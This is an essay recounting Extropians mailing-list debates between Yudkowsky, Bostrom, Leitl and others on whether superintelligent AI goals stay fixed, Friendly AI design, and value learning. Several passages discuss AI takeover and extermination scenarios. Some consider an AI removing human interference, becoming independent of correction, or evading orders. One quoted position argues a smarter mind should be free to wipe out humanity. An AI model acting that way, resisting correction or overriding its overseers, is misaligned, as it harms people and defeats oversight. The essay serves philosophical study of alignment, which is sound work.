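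He gave built-in orders a 1 per cent chance of getting people into "paradise" when the alternative was extermination. People would also have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same orders in their minds, and he thought that imposing lasting orders on human minds would divide the odds by another hundred. Together, the two guesses give one chance in ten thousand. He also thought that ensuring the AI was kind to people, whether or not kindness was moral, was as immoral as torturing children.

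Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should define a moral system that places great value on their survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The machine could work out how its makers had meant the system to apply in particular cases. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if they got it wrong, and Bostrom admitted that this might be the end of us. But he thought sensible safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision.

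That clause would help the screaming immortals, who could vote to change the rule that caused their torture. It would have to define who counts as a human descendant and what counts as a vote. Still, people are better off if they can correct mistakes later than if they must avoid every mistake at the start. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could steer the process, and compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck. Bostrom suggested climbing into the driver's seat before the truck picked up speed.

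### Should human survival come first?

Bostrom gave two reasons for favouring human survival even if morality turned out to be against it. One was that people want to survive. He wrote that he would put a premium on survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, and that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood. Bostrom was frankly stating a preference, which could not persuade someone who wanted above all to do right.

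Bostrom's other reason was meant to persuade even Yudkowsky. Human life might turn out to have great moral value after all, and then letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. The universe has so many resources that keeping people alive would use only a small share of them. He called this a "moral insurance policy".

Suppose, to use invented figures, that keeping people alive takes a millionth of the resources that a superintelligence could otherwise put to better use, and that if human life has great value, destroying it is as bad as wasting a tenth of those resources. The policy is then worth following as long as the chance that human life has great value is more than about one in a hundred thousand. Someone as unsure about morality as Yudkowsky said he was could hardly put the chance lower than that.

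Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way about machines less intelligent than people. In February 1999 he wrote that he did not intend to let badly programmed AIs of that kind wipe out humanity, since people might have intrinsic moral value. On 1 March Bostrom asked whether he would say the same of machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky said no, and that he was content to let such minds make their own judgements. He would still oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but he thought a mind intelligent enough to do it without risking a horrible mistake should be able to do it despite him.

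People take out insurance against what they do not know, so a superintelligence that knew the value of human life would not need it. But people would need insurance if the superintelligence knew that value and was indifferent to it. Such a mind could destroy humanity without being mistaken about anything, and overcoming Yudkowsky's opposition would show only how powerful it was.

### Internalism and externalism

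Philosophers had long debated the same question about people. According to internalism, a person who judges that she ought to do something is thereby moved, at least a little, to do it. According to externalism, the judgement moves her only if she also has a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right or to be fair to others. Yudkowsky used the word "Externalism" in a different sense, for his own policy of acting as if there were an objective morality, without necessarily believing in one.

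Yudkowsky's view of motives was closer to internalism. In December 1998 he wrote that statements about what should happen differ in content from predictions and observations, but that a mind processes all three by the same rules. In March 1999, describing how he thought people work, he wrote that if he thinks his purpose ought to be X, his purposes change as a result. He mentioned no further desire needed to bring about the change.

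The philosopher Michael Smith gave probably the best-known argument for internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a woman plans to vote for one party, and a friend persuades her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is decent and reasonably strong-willed, she will normally come to want to vote that way. Internalists expect this change, but externalists have to explain it by supposing that she already had a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this gave a false picture of good people, who care directly about their friends, honesty and other people's suffering, not just about doing whatever is right.

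Externalists point to the amoralist, whom David Brink defended in the 1980s as a real possibility. The amoralist agrees that stealing is wrong and understands why, but asks why that should matter to him. This description seems consistent. Depression is a more familiar case, since a man may still believe that he ought to help his family after he has lost all desire to do anything. If he can lose the motivation while keeping the belief, the two must be distinct.

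Internalists have replied in two ways. Some say that moral judgements move people only to the extent that they are rational, so the depressed man is being irrational. Others say that the amoralist doesn't really judge that stealing is wrong; he only knows that other people call it "wrong". Either reply may be correct about people, but neither offers much protection against a superintelligence. A machine might be irrational in the special sense of being unmoved by its moral judgements, and still be extremely good at prediction and planning. Or it might make no moral judgements of its own, but understand perfectly what people mean by theirs. Bostrom had assumed only this kind of understanding when he said in December that a superintelligence could work out the moral system implicit in people's use of words like "good" and "right".

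So internalism alone would not have been enough for Yudkowsky. He also needed every sufficiently intelligent mind to make moral judgements in the full sense, which includes being motivated by them. Internalism explains what making such a judgement involves, but not which minds will make one.

On 25 February 1999, Bostrom defined an agent as rational if and only if she chooses the actions that maximise her expected utility, where her present preferences determine what counts as utility. By this definition, it would be irrational for her to spend her life searching for objective values if she has no wish to find them. If she most wants to play the computer game Duke Nukem, and has taken the long-term consequences into account, then playing it is rational, though Bostrom granted that it might not be very noble.

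Anyone who agrees with Kant that reason can give us aims will reject the definition, and Bostrom stated it without much argument. But he didn't need it for his practical purpose. The woman at her computer game may be irrational in Kant's sense and still be very good at getting what she wants, and that ability is what makes a superintelligence dangerous. In the same message, Bostrom objected to starting with a search for objective values, because a mind that knows nothing about them cannot rule out that the search itself is the worst thing it could do.

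### Could a machine do without goals?

The argument of February 1999 began with a proposal in an FAQ that people could program posthumans to follow a moral code. Billy Brown, another member of the list, objected that this was mind control and would fail anyway. Bostrom replied on 23 February that he saw nothing wrong with shaping a mind that does not exist yet, and compared it to parents teaching their children morals. He considered altering an existing person against her will different, because it would violate rights she already has.

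Brown suggested that the FAQ mention only giving posthumans a thorough understanding of human moral codes and respect for them. Bostrom replied, "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." He wanted the machines to care about respecting human rights for its own sake, as most people care about their children.

On 25 February, Yudkowsky repeated that an AI needs no initial goals, and added that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all. In his view, goals were a peculiarity of human minds, and a machine's choices would follow from everything it knew. He compared this with human emotion. Anger gives a man the goal of hitting someone and also changes his opinion of that person. Since choices depend on knowledge, Yudkowsky expected them to change as knowledge grew, even if only very slightly.

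Bostrom thought that intelligent behaviour requires goals by definition. On 27 February he explained that intelligent behaviour is smart, purposeful action, and that an action is purposeful because the agent is trying to achieve something. He did not think emotions were necessary. He imagined a cold but shrewd military commander who feels nothing and does his job well, but who must still have the goal of defeating the enemy. Bostrom called an agent's ultimate goals its fundamental values.

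Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed partly because they used "goal" in different senses. Yudkowsky meant a particular object in a mind, something a programmer could point to in the code. Bostrom meant whatever the agent is trying to bring about. A program that reliably won at chess without any line of code describing winning could have a goal in Bostrom's sense but not in Yudkowsky's. Bostrom's point is sound on his own definition, but it doesn't show that a machine keeps its goals in one place, separate from its knowledge. If its goals are spread through everything it knows, Yudkowsky's remark about the third decimal place still applies, and learning more could change those goals.

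### Conversions and crystals

Brown doubted that a posthuman mind's fundamental values would last. He expected it to think hard about them, find them imperfect and amend them, and he asked what would happen when it began to improve its own goal system. Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?" People can drop a subgoal that no longer serves a deeper goal, but they have no standard for rejecting a value that doesn't rest on a deeper one.

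On 28 February Bostrom concluded that fundamental values can change, but that people do not change them deliberately and rationally. He allowed one exception, a "mind-scan" situation described in his earlier message. Brown had written about people having to apply their values to situations nobody foresaw, and about AIs adopting alien ways of making decisions. Bostrom did not count either as a change of fundamental values, because a mind can alter its methods and still pursue the same goal.

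Yudkowsky answered within the hour that people switch fundamental values all the time, for instance whenever they change religion. He argued that if Bostrom said these were not the person's true fundamental values, then "make people happy" would not be an AI's true fundamental value either. He also gave himself as an example, saying his values had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to doing what is right.

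Bostrom replied on 1 March that values may change without a rational choice, as they do at puberty. He argued that people may also be wrong about which of their values are fundamental. If believers really cared about nothing more than their ideology, they would all be willing to suffer torment and death for it, and most are not. People may also find that two values they had thought fundamental conflict, and then they have to settle on a weighted combination of the two. He added that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do the best thing to do", which is uninformative.

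Yudkowsky had a fair answer to that last remark. He would stop working for the Singularity if he came to think it wrong, so he ranked doing right above it. The aim of doing right therefore affected what he did, but it could guide him only through some belief about what was right.

He then asked whether someone raised as a New Age believer who later becomes an agnostic has made a rational choice. Bostrom replied that belief in the healing power of crystals is a mistaken factual belief, not a value, and that the believer would be rational to give it up given the evidence. Yudkowsky thought Bostrom was bending the facts to fit his theory. He wrote that New Agers accept crystals as part of a coming age of warmth, love and kindness that will overcome cold logic, not as the simplest explanation of some misreported cures. Bostrom maintained that if one person thinks crystals heal and another thinks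 they don't, at least one of them is wrong about a fact.

He was right about that, but the convert may have changed in other ways too. One could test this by convincing a believer that crystals cure no one and seeing what she does with them. If she throws them away and sees a doctor, she had wanted to be well and was wrong about the means. If she keeps them and still goes to the meetings, she valued something that did not depend on the crystals working. Real converts are probably often a mixture of the two, so they are poor evidence for either side.

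Yudkowsky's description of New Agers also weakens his argument. If they believe in crystals because of what they value, then evidence about crystals will hardly change those values. His better example was the purposes that people learn in childhood along with a set of supposed facts. He wrote that if someone refutes enough of those facts, the justification for the purpose eventually fails, and the person loses the purpose too. Bostrom could answer that a purpose which needs a justification was never fundamental.

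### Did Bostrom make his claim true by definition?

Bostrom can always give that answer, and Yudkowsky saw why this is a problem. If Bostrom can call every value that someone rationally gives up non-fundamental, and every other change non-rational, no change could count against his view. Yudkowsky asked whether "fundamental values" just meant whichever values do not change, and challenged Bostrom to say what they consist of in the mind.

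Some of Bostrom's own remarks support the charge. On 23 February he wrote that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, "per definition". The next day he said he was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference one would not want to change. That definition makes his claim trivially true, but the claim then gives no assurance about machines. Programmers who installed respect for human rights in a machine could not know whether it was a fundamental value until they saw whether the machine wanted to get rid of it.

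On 3 March Bostrom described RatioBot, a robot that moves around a small two-dimensional world on a computer screen. It contains a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value. It also has a module that simulates every sequence of actions up to ten moves ahead, compares the results with the list, and carries out the sequence that leads to the highest number. If the robot can move in four directions, there are 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves to check, and more than a trillion of twenty. RatioBotII, which is slightly smarter, therefore has another module that looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals for the simulator to aim at, but only the values on the list are fundamental.

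Bostrom has now said which values are fundamental without mentioning whether they change, so whether the robot would change them is an open question. Suppose the list gives 10 to standing on a blue square and 4 to standing on a red one, and the robot can also swap the two numbers. After a swap, it would go and stand on red. But it has to decide whether to swap using its current list, which gives that outcome 4. Keeping the list and going to blue scores 10, so the robot doesn't swap the numbers.

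The robot, which prefers blue, would decide differently if someone moved every robot that preferred red onto the blue square and kept all the others on red. Swapping its numbers would make it prefer red and so get it to blue, which is the better outcome by its present list. So a mind can rationally change even a fundamental value when the change serves that very value, and Bostrom's claim needs exceptions for such cases. The claim follows from how the robot works and is not true by definition, since it would then have no exceptions. The robot judges every outcome, including changes to itself, by the values it has at the time. Programmers could build a robot that worked differently, for which the claim would not hold.

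The charge is harder to answer for people, because nobody can look inside a person's head and find a list of values. Bostrom agreed that the human mind does not work like RatioBot, and he had said that he knew his own fundamental values only approximately. Roughly, he wanted everyone to have the chance to be healthy and happy, to live as long as they liked, and to grow into new kinds of beings with far richer minds. If he had to choose, he would put his friends and those he loved before strangers, and living people before merely possible ones.

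His point about conflicting values has a similar weakness. Suppose a woman values honesty and kindness above everything else, and the two conflict when a friend asks her opinion of a bad novel. She decides that kindness counts for twice as much. Bostrom would say that neither value was fundamental and that the weighted sum is. But if a deeper value led her to choose those weights, the sum is not fundamental either. Otherwise, she has deliberately rearranged her deepest values without any standard to guide her, which Bostrom had said people do not do rationally. He could reply that she was discovering weights she had always had. That may be so, but a superintelligence that "discovered" it had never cared very much about people would be as dangerous to them as one that had changed its values.

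Yudkowsky pressed Bostrom with a thought experiment. A Power, the list's word for a vastly superhuman mind, appears and reveals that all Powers share Bostrom's values, except that they leave out the word "blissful". Would he change his goals or refuse to listen? Bostrom replied that he might conclude he had misdescribed what he wanted. He said he did not understand the idea that values are true or false, but he can learn from the Powers without it, because their view may be good evidence about what he would want on reflection. The reply works because the difference is small. If the Powers had left out letting everyone live, he could hardly have blamed careless wording, and he would have had to say whether he would follow them.

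By then Yudkowsky and Bostrom had each limited the conclusions they drew from the human examples. Yudkowsky said he was describing how people work, not how an AI must work. He still insisted that any facts, goals and reasoning methods programmers put into an AI would be wrong, and that the AI would replace them whatever anyone did. Bostrom thought this was an open question, and believed that enough care could probably prevent the mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate us.

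### Bostrom's compromise

On 24 February, before most of this argument about fundamental values, Bostrom had proposed a way for him and Yudkowsky to agree on a design despite disagreeing about morality. Programmers would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value but leave them completely free to think about moral questions. Once the machines were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes, programmers would also give them full control over their own structure and motives. Bostrom argued that if there is an objective morality, the superintelligences should discover it and change their values in spite of the defaults, so Yudkowsky should have nothing to object to.

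Bostrom was in effect offering a bet that pays whichever of them is right about motives:

| | If knowing the good moves a mind to pursue it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Start with respect for human rights | The machine corrects its starting values where they are wrong | The machine respects human rights |
| Start with no values | The machine does what is right | Nothing makes the machine care about people |

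The starting values make no difference to where the machine ends up in the first column, but they may save everyone's life in the second. Including them therefore seems better, whatever the odds.

On 23 February Yudkowsky had made a similar offer in reverse, asking Bostrom to agree not to put in any safeguards against changing the goals, since they would make no difference if Bostrom was right about fundamental values. Bostrom agreed for superintelligences but kept cruder controls for early machines that do not fully understand what they are doing, such as a household robot that shuts down when it is about to fall downstairs. Yudkowsky's version is a worse bet for Bostrom, who would want the safeguards if he turned out to be wrong.

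Yudkowsky replied that he would be happy with Bostrom's terms as the outcome of a rational debate, but explained why he would still prefer something else. He did not accept that the starting values were harmless in the first column, because he still feared that built-in goals would clash with the ones the machine derived for itself and drive it insane. If that is a serious risk, the top left cell of the table is worse than the one below it, and the bet has a downside. He gave no example of a program that had failed in this way. Ordinary programs weigh competing aims all the time, though they do not rewrite themselves as this machine would.

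Brown had a more practical worry about how anyone would make sure that a machine applied its values as intended. Brown imagined a machine whose makers had taught it that harming humans is wrong. It might extend this to all sentient life, then to all living things, and decide that killing cows is equivalent to killing people. Since force is permissible to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom proposed also giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its makers meant them. Brown was not convinced that principles could settle so much, because even people who share a philosophy quarrel bitterly over what it requires.

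Brown's machine holds a moral belief that harming humans is wrong, and it looks for the general principle behind that belief. A machine that simply wanted people to be safe would have no such reason to extend its concern to cows. Bostrom had the second kind of machine in mind, and that line of reasoning would not sway it. But good moral arguments would not sway it either, and the compromise was supposed to leave it open to them.

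It is hard to see how one machine could do everything Bostrom promised. If it values human rights for their own sake, then on his account it will not want to give them up, even if it discovers that an objective morality condemns them. If that discovery would make it give them up, then it cares more about objective morality, and human rights are only its best guess about what morality requires. Bostrom's remarks in December suggest that he wanted a machine that would keep human rights regardless, because he was ready to favour human survival even at some cost to morality. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would follow objective morality, even if its best guess changed and it decided that people should die.

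## How can a mind change its plans and abilities without changing its goals?

Bostrom had asked for a machine that would care about human rights for their own sake but would still give them up if it discovered a better morality. Whether one mind can do both depends on what learning can change in it. Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list in September 2000, and at length the following June in *Creating Friendly AI*, that a mind's predictions should change whenever it learns something, and its plans should change with them. He argued that its ultimate goals will change only if its designers have given it a way to revise them.

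### Where a plan gets its value

Yudkowsky called his scheme of supergoals and subgoals a causal goal system, meaning that value passes back from a goal to whatever the mind predicts will lead to it. For the commuter who has lost her keys, finding them is worth 12.29, which is 83 per cent of the 14.81 difference in value between getting to work and not getting there. Getting to work leads, among other things, to a goal that Yudkowsky labels B, which might be a day's pay. Suppose she inherits some money, and the value of the pay falls to 10. In Yudkowsky's example, this lowers the value of getting to work from 23.75 to 19, as it would if, for instance, the pay had been worth 15 and she was 95 per cent sure of earning it. Not getting there is still worth 8.94, so the difference is now 10.06, and 83 per cent of that is 8.35. Finding the keys is now worth almost a third less to her, although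 she has learned nothing new about them.

In the table, the first two rows use Yudkowsky's figures and the last two use invented ones.

| What has happened | Getting to work | Not getting there | Difference | Chance that the keys get her there | Value of finding the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary morning | 23.75 | 8.94 | 14.81 | 83% | 12.29 |
| She needs the pay less | 19.00 | 8.94 | 10.06 | 83% | 8.35 |
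| She hears that the car may not start | 23.75 | 8.94 | 14.81 | 40% | 5.92 |
| A colleague offers to cover for her | 23.75 | 20.00 | 3.75 | 83% | 3.11 |

She has less reason to search in each of the last three rows, but her final goals don't have to change in any of them.

Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as a convenience. A mind with enough computing power could judge every possible action directly by how well it would serve the supergoal, but no real mind has that much power. The chess program Deep Blue relied on brute force and did not divide the game into subgoals. Even so, it could not follow every line of play to a win or a loss, so it scored positions partly by counting pieces. Pieces have no value of their own in chess, so a good player gives up her queen without regret if that wins the game.

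Some subgoals are harder to recognise because people stick to them even when they seem useless. Yudkowsky's example is a traveller who always leaves for the airport half an hour early, even on days when she expects no delay. If missing a flight is as bad for her as losing ten hours, the habit is worthwhile as long as it saves her from missing more than one flight in twenty. The rule serves the same purpose as her judgement, even on mornings when she seems to be following it against that judgement, and it covers mishaps she would never think to list, such as twisting an ankle in the terminal.

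People also come to treat such rules as sacred. Yudkowsky suggested that someone may keep an oath better if she swears it without exceptions, because knowing that breaking it would make sense in rare cases weakens her resolve. She may therefore do well to treat breaking it as unthinkable, while an AI without that weakness might not need to. People who treat rules this way lose track of which of their values are means and which are ends, which helps to explain why the examples of converts and New Agers in 1999 did so little to settle his disagreement with Bostrom.

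### What learning changes

Yudkowsky's three sponge cases, with a fourth added, fit into a table:

| | Believes that water wets and fire burns | Believes that fire wets and water burns |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the sponge wet | Puts it in water | Sets it on fire |
| Wants the sponge burnt | Sets it on fire | Puts it in water |

Yudkowsky added that a mind may change its actions after it observes what water and fire really do. It then moves from the right-hand column to the left-hand one but stays in the same row.

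The mind in the bottom row kept putting sponges in water while it was mistaken about fire and water. That suited anyone who prefers wet sponges, so from their point of view the mind became worse when it learned the truth.

The link between knowledge and action, and the link between values and action, can be written as one sum:

value of an action = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action) × (value of the outcome)

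Intelligence, in the sense the debate settled on, makes a mind's probabilities more accurate and lets it think of more actions. The mind's values determine which outcomes it will use those improvements to reach, so morality must be among those values if it is to guide the mind as an end. The values contain no observations of water or fire, so a mind could correct every probability in the sum without changing a single value.

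A machine can use knowledge about morality to predict what people will do or to work out what its own goals require. Suppose it learns that people consider stealing wrong. If none of its supergoals concerns what people consider wrong, this fact only helps it predict their behavior, such as who will lock the door and who will call the police. It may then steal less, or steal more carefully. If one of its supergoals is to do what people would judge right, the same fact gives it a reason to leave their property alone even when nobody is looking. Bostrom's superintelligence that understands good and evil but doesn't care is a machine of the first kind.

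On 6 September 2000, Yudkowsky replied to Jason Joel Thompson, who had suggested that a superior intelligence would surely detect whatever limited its efficacy and find a way round it. Yudkowsky said that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals. Past a certain level of intelligence, he wrote, "you can tell the AI what to do, but not how to do it". Thompson was right about orders that concern means. A machine whose goal is to deliver parcels quickly, but which has orders never to use the motorway, will treat the order as an obstacle and may well get round it. But the goal of delivering parcels doesn't limit the machine's efficacy, because efficacy can only be judged against a goal.

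An onlooker can't see a mind's goal, only what the mind does. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary adding machine that moves through a world of numbers. It comes to 62 and adds 5, which doesn't reveal a goal, since it might add 5 to everything. Then it adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An onlooker suspects that it is aiming at 67, and predicts that it will add 3 to 64. But if it later comes to 61 and adds 8, the onlooker has to consider that it may never have had an aim, only a separate reflex for each number it had met. Someone has to watch a mind in varied circumstances to tell what it wants, and even a long run of consistent behaviour may come from something with no single goal.

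Yudkowsky wrote that subgoals "twinkle and shift" as the world changes, even if the supergoals never do. Designers who wanted supergoals to shift too might have to build that in deliberately. He was describing an AI designed to keep its beliefs separate from its ultimate goals. *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki entry on the book, quotes his term for this, a "cleanly causal goal system", in which subgoals are only beliefs about what leads to what. He thought the human mind did not work this way.

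### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

Yudkowsky had first tried out much of this on the Extropians, in an argument that grew out of a thread congratulating him and Atkins. A member signing as Zero Powers wrote that he knew why people would want AI to be friendly, but asked why the AI would want to be friendly to them. He said that in its place he would probably find lesser minds unworthy of his attention, and would feel that they were exploiting him when he could be out exploring. Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Zero Powers would feel this way because he was an evolved human whose ancestors had needed to notice when others were cheating or exploiting them, and that nobody could work out what a superintelligence would do by consulting such feelings. He added that, if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, the superintelligence should do as we ask "for lack of anything better to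 do".

Finney objected to that last remark. He argued that before an AI became superintelligent, it would be as smart as an ordinary human, before that as smart as a very dumb one, and before that only a coding aid. Somebody would have to direct it at those early stages because, like Eurisko, it couldn't choose its own goals. The ability to decide what to do wouldn't emerge by itself as the program approached the human level either. Choosing requires a ranking of the options, so a system that chooses its own goals seemed contradictory to him, "like proving your own axioms". Programmers could build a machine that followed their instructions, but he couldn't see what they would replace those instructions with when they turned them off.

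Yudkowsky answered fifteen minutes later, "Then there's no problem, is there?" He presumably meant that a machine that cannot invent goals will keep the ones its programmers gave it. But Finney's argument also undermines Yudkowsky's own remark. A machine that ranks nothing above anything else won't do as people ask for lack of anything better, because it would have to rank helping them above doing nothing.

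Two days later Yudkowsky gave a plainer answer. Jon Reeves had asked what motive a superintelligence could have for exterminating several billion people, which would surely take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky said it would have none, but the danger was that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and would use them for spare parts. Reeves also expected it to value diversity, as most intelligent beings do, and Yudkowsky asked how that value would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". He said friendliness would get in because the programmers would put it there, although in 1998 he had told programmers to keep arbitrary goals out.

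Zero Powers was not satisfied, because he expected the machine to ask why it was here and whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders. Yudkowsky argued that if there is no objective morality, such questions have no answers. The AI's original goals would lack an ultimate justification, as its programmers would have admitted at the outset, but that alone would be no reason to abandon them. It should give them up only for better ones. If there is an objective morality, he wrote, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway".

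Zero Powers said this amounted to conceding that there was little assurance of a human-friendly AI. He was right about the second possibility, since the AI's friendliness would then depend on what the objective morality requires. Another member, xgl, had read Yudkowsky's writings in the same way and said that he would approach such a mind "with fear and trembling", even if it was humanity's best alternative. In September 2000 Yudkowsky still left open the possibility of an objective morality, though he later changed his mind about it. His answer on the first possibility is better but incomplete, as Finney's point about ranking shows. The AI needs a standard for judging an alternative superior, and if its goals don't already contain one, its designers must supply it.

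In a similar exchange, Zero Powers asked whether anyone could teach a machine friendship without teaching it about enmity, or engineer reciprocation without suggesting cheating. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect the AI to reciprocate, which he considered a human trait. He wanted programmers to be friendly to it because they would then tell it the truth and try to help it understand, which he thought was necessary to build a coherent mind. The AI would no doubt learn what enmity is, but under his scheme that knowledge would help it predict how enemies behave without giving it a reason to become one.

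### Curiosity and self-improvement as means

Zero Powers also thought that a superintelligence would need curiosity, and that a curious mind would not sit around granting wishes. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would seek knowledge in order to grant them better. It would not need to feel a surge of pleasure at seeing a new solar system, because goals and the ability to model reality were enough. When a member named Emlyn asked for more detail on 30 September, Yudkowsky explained that an AI needs curiosity to learn and discover, and needs to learn and discover to become more effective at changing the world, which lets it be Friendly more effectively. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, which an AI could want solely because it would then do its job better.

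In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a later essay, Yudkowsky argued that a mind with purely calculated curiosity would still explore where it had no specific reason to look, because it would know that much important knowledge turns up that way. Suppose investigating ten obscure questions uses 1 unit of resources each, and the mind expects one of them, without knowing which, to yield something worth 30 units. Investigating all ten gains it 20 units overall, so it has reason to do so even if it doesn't value the answers for their own sake. If an inquiry turns out to harm people, a mind that values knowledge only as a means to helping them will stop, whereas a mind that values knowledge for its own sake, as humans do, has to weigh the knowledge against the harm.

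Zero Powers observed that an AI that is better at manipulating reality is also better at being unfriendly. He said he would certainly hope that an enemy who learned vastly faster than he did was not very curious. His observation is correct, and Yudkowsky's scheme implies it. Curiosity is useful both to an AI that wants to help people and to one that wants to break them down for parts, so we can't tell which kind an AI is from its curiosity. The objection applies to anyone who relies on a machine's love of learning to make it kind, but Yudkowsky no longer did.

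Yudkowsky was less convincing about conflicts between the AI and the people around it. Another member had argued that any intelligent system will see rebellion as a logical response if others control it and stand in the way of its goals. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans would remove human interference with that goal, but he said it would not remove the humans, because that would be "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal". But an AI that adds up benefits might calculate that getting rid of one obstructive person would help a thousand others, and by that calculation the subgoal would serve the supergoal. Whether his assurance holds depends on whether the supergoal permits harming someone for the benefit of others. He also expected the AI to develop nanotechnology and become independent of human interference, so people could not count on correcting such an error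 afterwards.

Emlyn had suggested having several top-level goals that would come into conflict, to which Yudkowsky responded, "Quintuple bonus BLEAH!" A post of 1 October gave a reason for insisting on one. To choose, the AI must be able to rank any two states of the world, and two independent goals may rank them differently. The single goal can still have parts, such as maximizing A while keeping B at or above some minimum. That would probably give Emlyn much of what he wanted, though someone would have to decide in advance how the parts combine. The post also warned that "make people happy" was far too vague a goal, because a machine would need a procedure for ranking every possible state of the world.

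### Leitl's objections

Eugene Leitl (2000) believed that Yudkowsky was ignoring evolution. As Leitl understood Yudkowsky's plan, the first AI to take off would occupy its niche so fast that nobody else could follow, and would then act as "a pet god". But he warned that if a machine keeps rewriting itself, natural selection could act on it through any gap its makers have overlooked.

Leitl, one of Yudkowsky's sharpest critics, agreed with him that intelligence does not make a mind kind. When J. R. Molloy wrote that our artificial descendants would be friendly because that was the intelligent way to go, Leitl called this irrelevant. He argued that humans are intelligent and also the biggest predators on the planet, because intelligence "allows them to pursue their agenda on a grander scale". He thought cats or weasels in our position would have done worse.

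Molloy proposed letting millions of AIs compete to reproduce, terminating the unfriendly ones, and breeding from the rest, as people do with domestic animals. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion of them and certify that each would be harmless in every situation. He also denied that cooperation would arise by itself. He argued that it arises when parties meet repeatedly, recognise one another, and both gain by it, and that a superintelligence would gain about as much from people as people do from an ant colony three streets away. Leitl added that if people use a dangerous system widely enough and for long enough, it will either reveal an existing malign tendency or mutate into something malign. Culling selects for behaviour, so it can't distinguish a machine that wants to help from one that behaves well for some other reason.

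Leitl's dispute with Yudkowsky began when Leitl wrote that the first self-enhancing AI would wipe out all its competitors and then "radiate" into many different kinds, as animals do when they reach an empty island. Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make diversifying a good subgoal. He argued that it would not serve an AI whose goal was to be friendly, to survive, to be happy, or to maximise anything in the outside world. Leitl answered that no mind has to choose it, because selection begins as soon as something copies itself imperfectly and resources are limited, whatever the copies want.

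Yudkowsky and Leitl were both right, because Yudkowsky was asking what one mind would decide and Leitl was describing what happens to a population. One of a thousand copies of a friendly AI might contain an error that makes it want to copy itself. If its line doubles every round while the others stay as they are, after ten rounds it has 1,024 members and there are still 999 others. Most of the machines now have a different goal, although none of them has learned anything or changed its mind. Separating beliefs from goals doesn't prevent this. But a friendly AI would foresee the danger and want to check its copies for errors as a subgoal of friendliness, which might protect them. Leitl thought that this would require an exquisitely brittle design, and that Yudkowsky was making a lot of complex assumptions.

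Leitl also disliked the vocabulary. He complained that "Friendly" means different things to different people, and that even the Nazis thought they were ridding the world of an ancient evil. If Yudkowsky wanted to impose his own idea of friendliness on everyone, Leitl said, he should call it "Eliezer-Friendly". Leitl associated the word "goals" with an obsolete kind of AI in which a program searches step by step for a path from axioms to a conclusion. He preferred to describe a system by its states and the forces that move it from one to another.

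Yudkowsky partly answered the complaint about goals in his 2001 book, where he warned readers not to take the boxes in his diagram literally. He said a goal might be a complex of memories and experiences, related to the diagram as a programmer's thoughts are to a flowchart. But Leitl expected the first real AI to come from copying the brain or from artificial evolution, and he doubted that people could program one by hand. Yudkowsky could find no single level of the human mind at which its supergoals lie. If Leitl was right, the makers of an AI might not be able to find its supergoals either, let alone put friendliness among them.

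### Content, acquisition and structure

Leitl's objection to the word "Friendly" raises the question of who decides what it means. Yudkowsky addressed this in 2001 by dividing the design problem into three parts. Content is the problem of building an AI that makes a given decision correctly, acquisition is the problem of building one that can learn what is Friendly, and structure is the problem of building one that wants to learn it.

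In his example of a planet of quarrelling drivers, an AI controls the traffic and everybody wants fewer accidents. If the AI directs cars to the safer side of the road, its content is right on that point. If it can work out which side is safer from the accident records, and can find out from people what they mean by an accident, it has the ability to acquire such content. Suppose it has chosen the wrong side and its programmers tell it so. An AI with a good structure treats this as information about how to achieve the goal it already had, whereas one with a bad structure may understand the programmers perfectly and still keep directing cars to the wrong side.

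For the content of the AI's goals, Yudkowsky assumed what he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause unwanted pain, death or alteration, should try to prevent these where it sees them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. He knew that this left hard cases. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, nobody can interfere with a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to ask for help. Yudkowsky quoted the passage and inserted questions, asking whether these citizens hadn't seen the madness coming and why they hadn't authorised help in advance. In 1998 he had used a similar horror against Bostrom as an objection to building in any values, but by 2001 he was treating the problem as a matter of "fine detail".

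He could do so because he thought that an AI that can learn what is Friendly, and wants to, will correct mistakes in its content. Particular errors are therefore still risks, but small ones. He considered programmer error nearly certain, so he thought any argument that Friendly AI is feasible had to show that the architecture could recover from it. Designers can also hope to finish an architecture, while they would never finish writing out all the right decisions. Similarly, human genes contain a limited amount of information about how to build the hippocampus, the part of the brain that lays down memories, but there is no such limit on what a person may go on to remember.

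The same view made Yudkowsky impatient with lists of prohibitions. On the Extropians list, he had quoted advice to programmers not to worry about loopholes, because an AI that was any good would not want to exploit them. If using a loophole would be the friendly thing to do in some unusual case, closing it amounts to ordering the AI to be unfriendly. For example, a rule against ever entering a house without permission would keep out firemen as well as burglars.

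He wrote that, in the extreme case, programmers might need no theory of content. They could answer the AI's questions about real and imaginary cases, and it would generalise from their answers and ask about their reasons. Even someone answering on gut instinct "might" succeed. He stressed "might" because an AI that starts without strong ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

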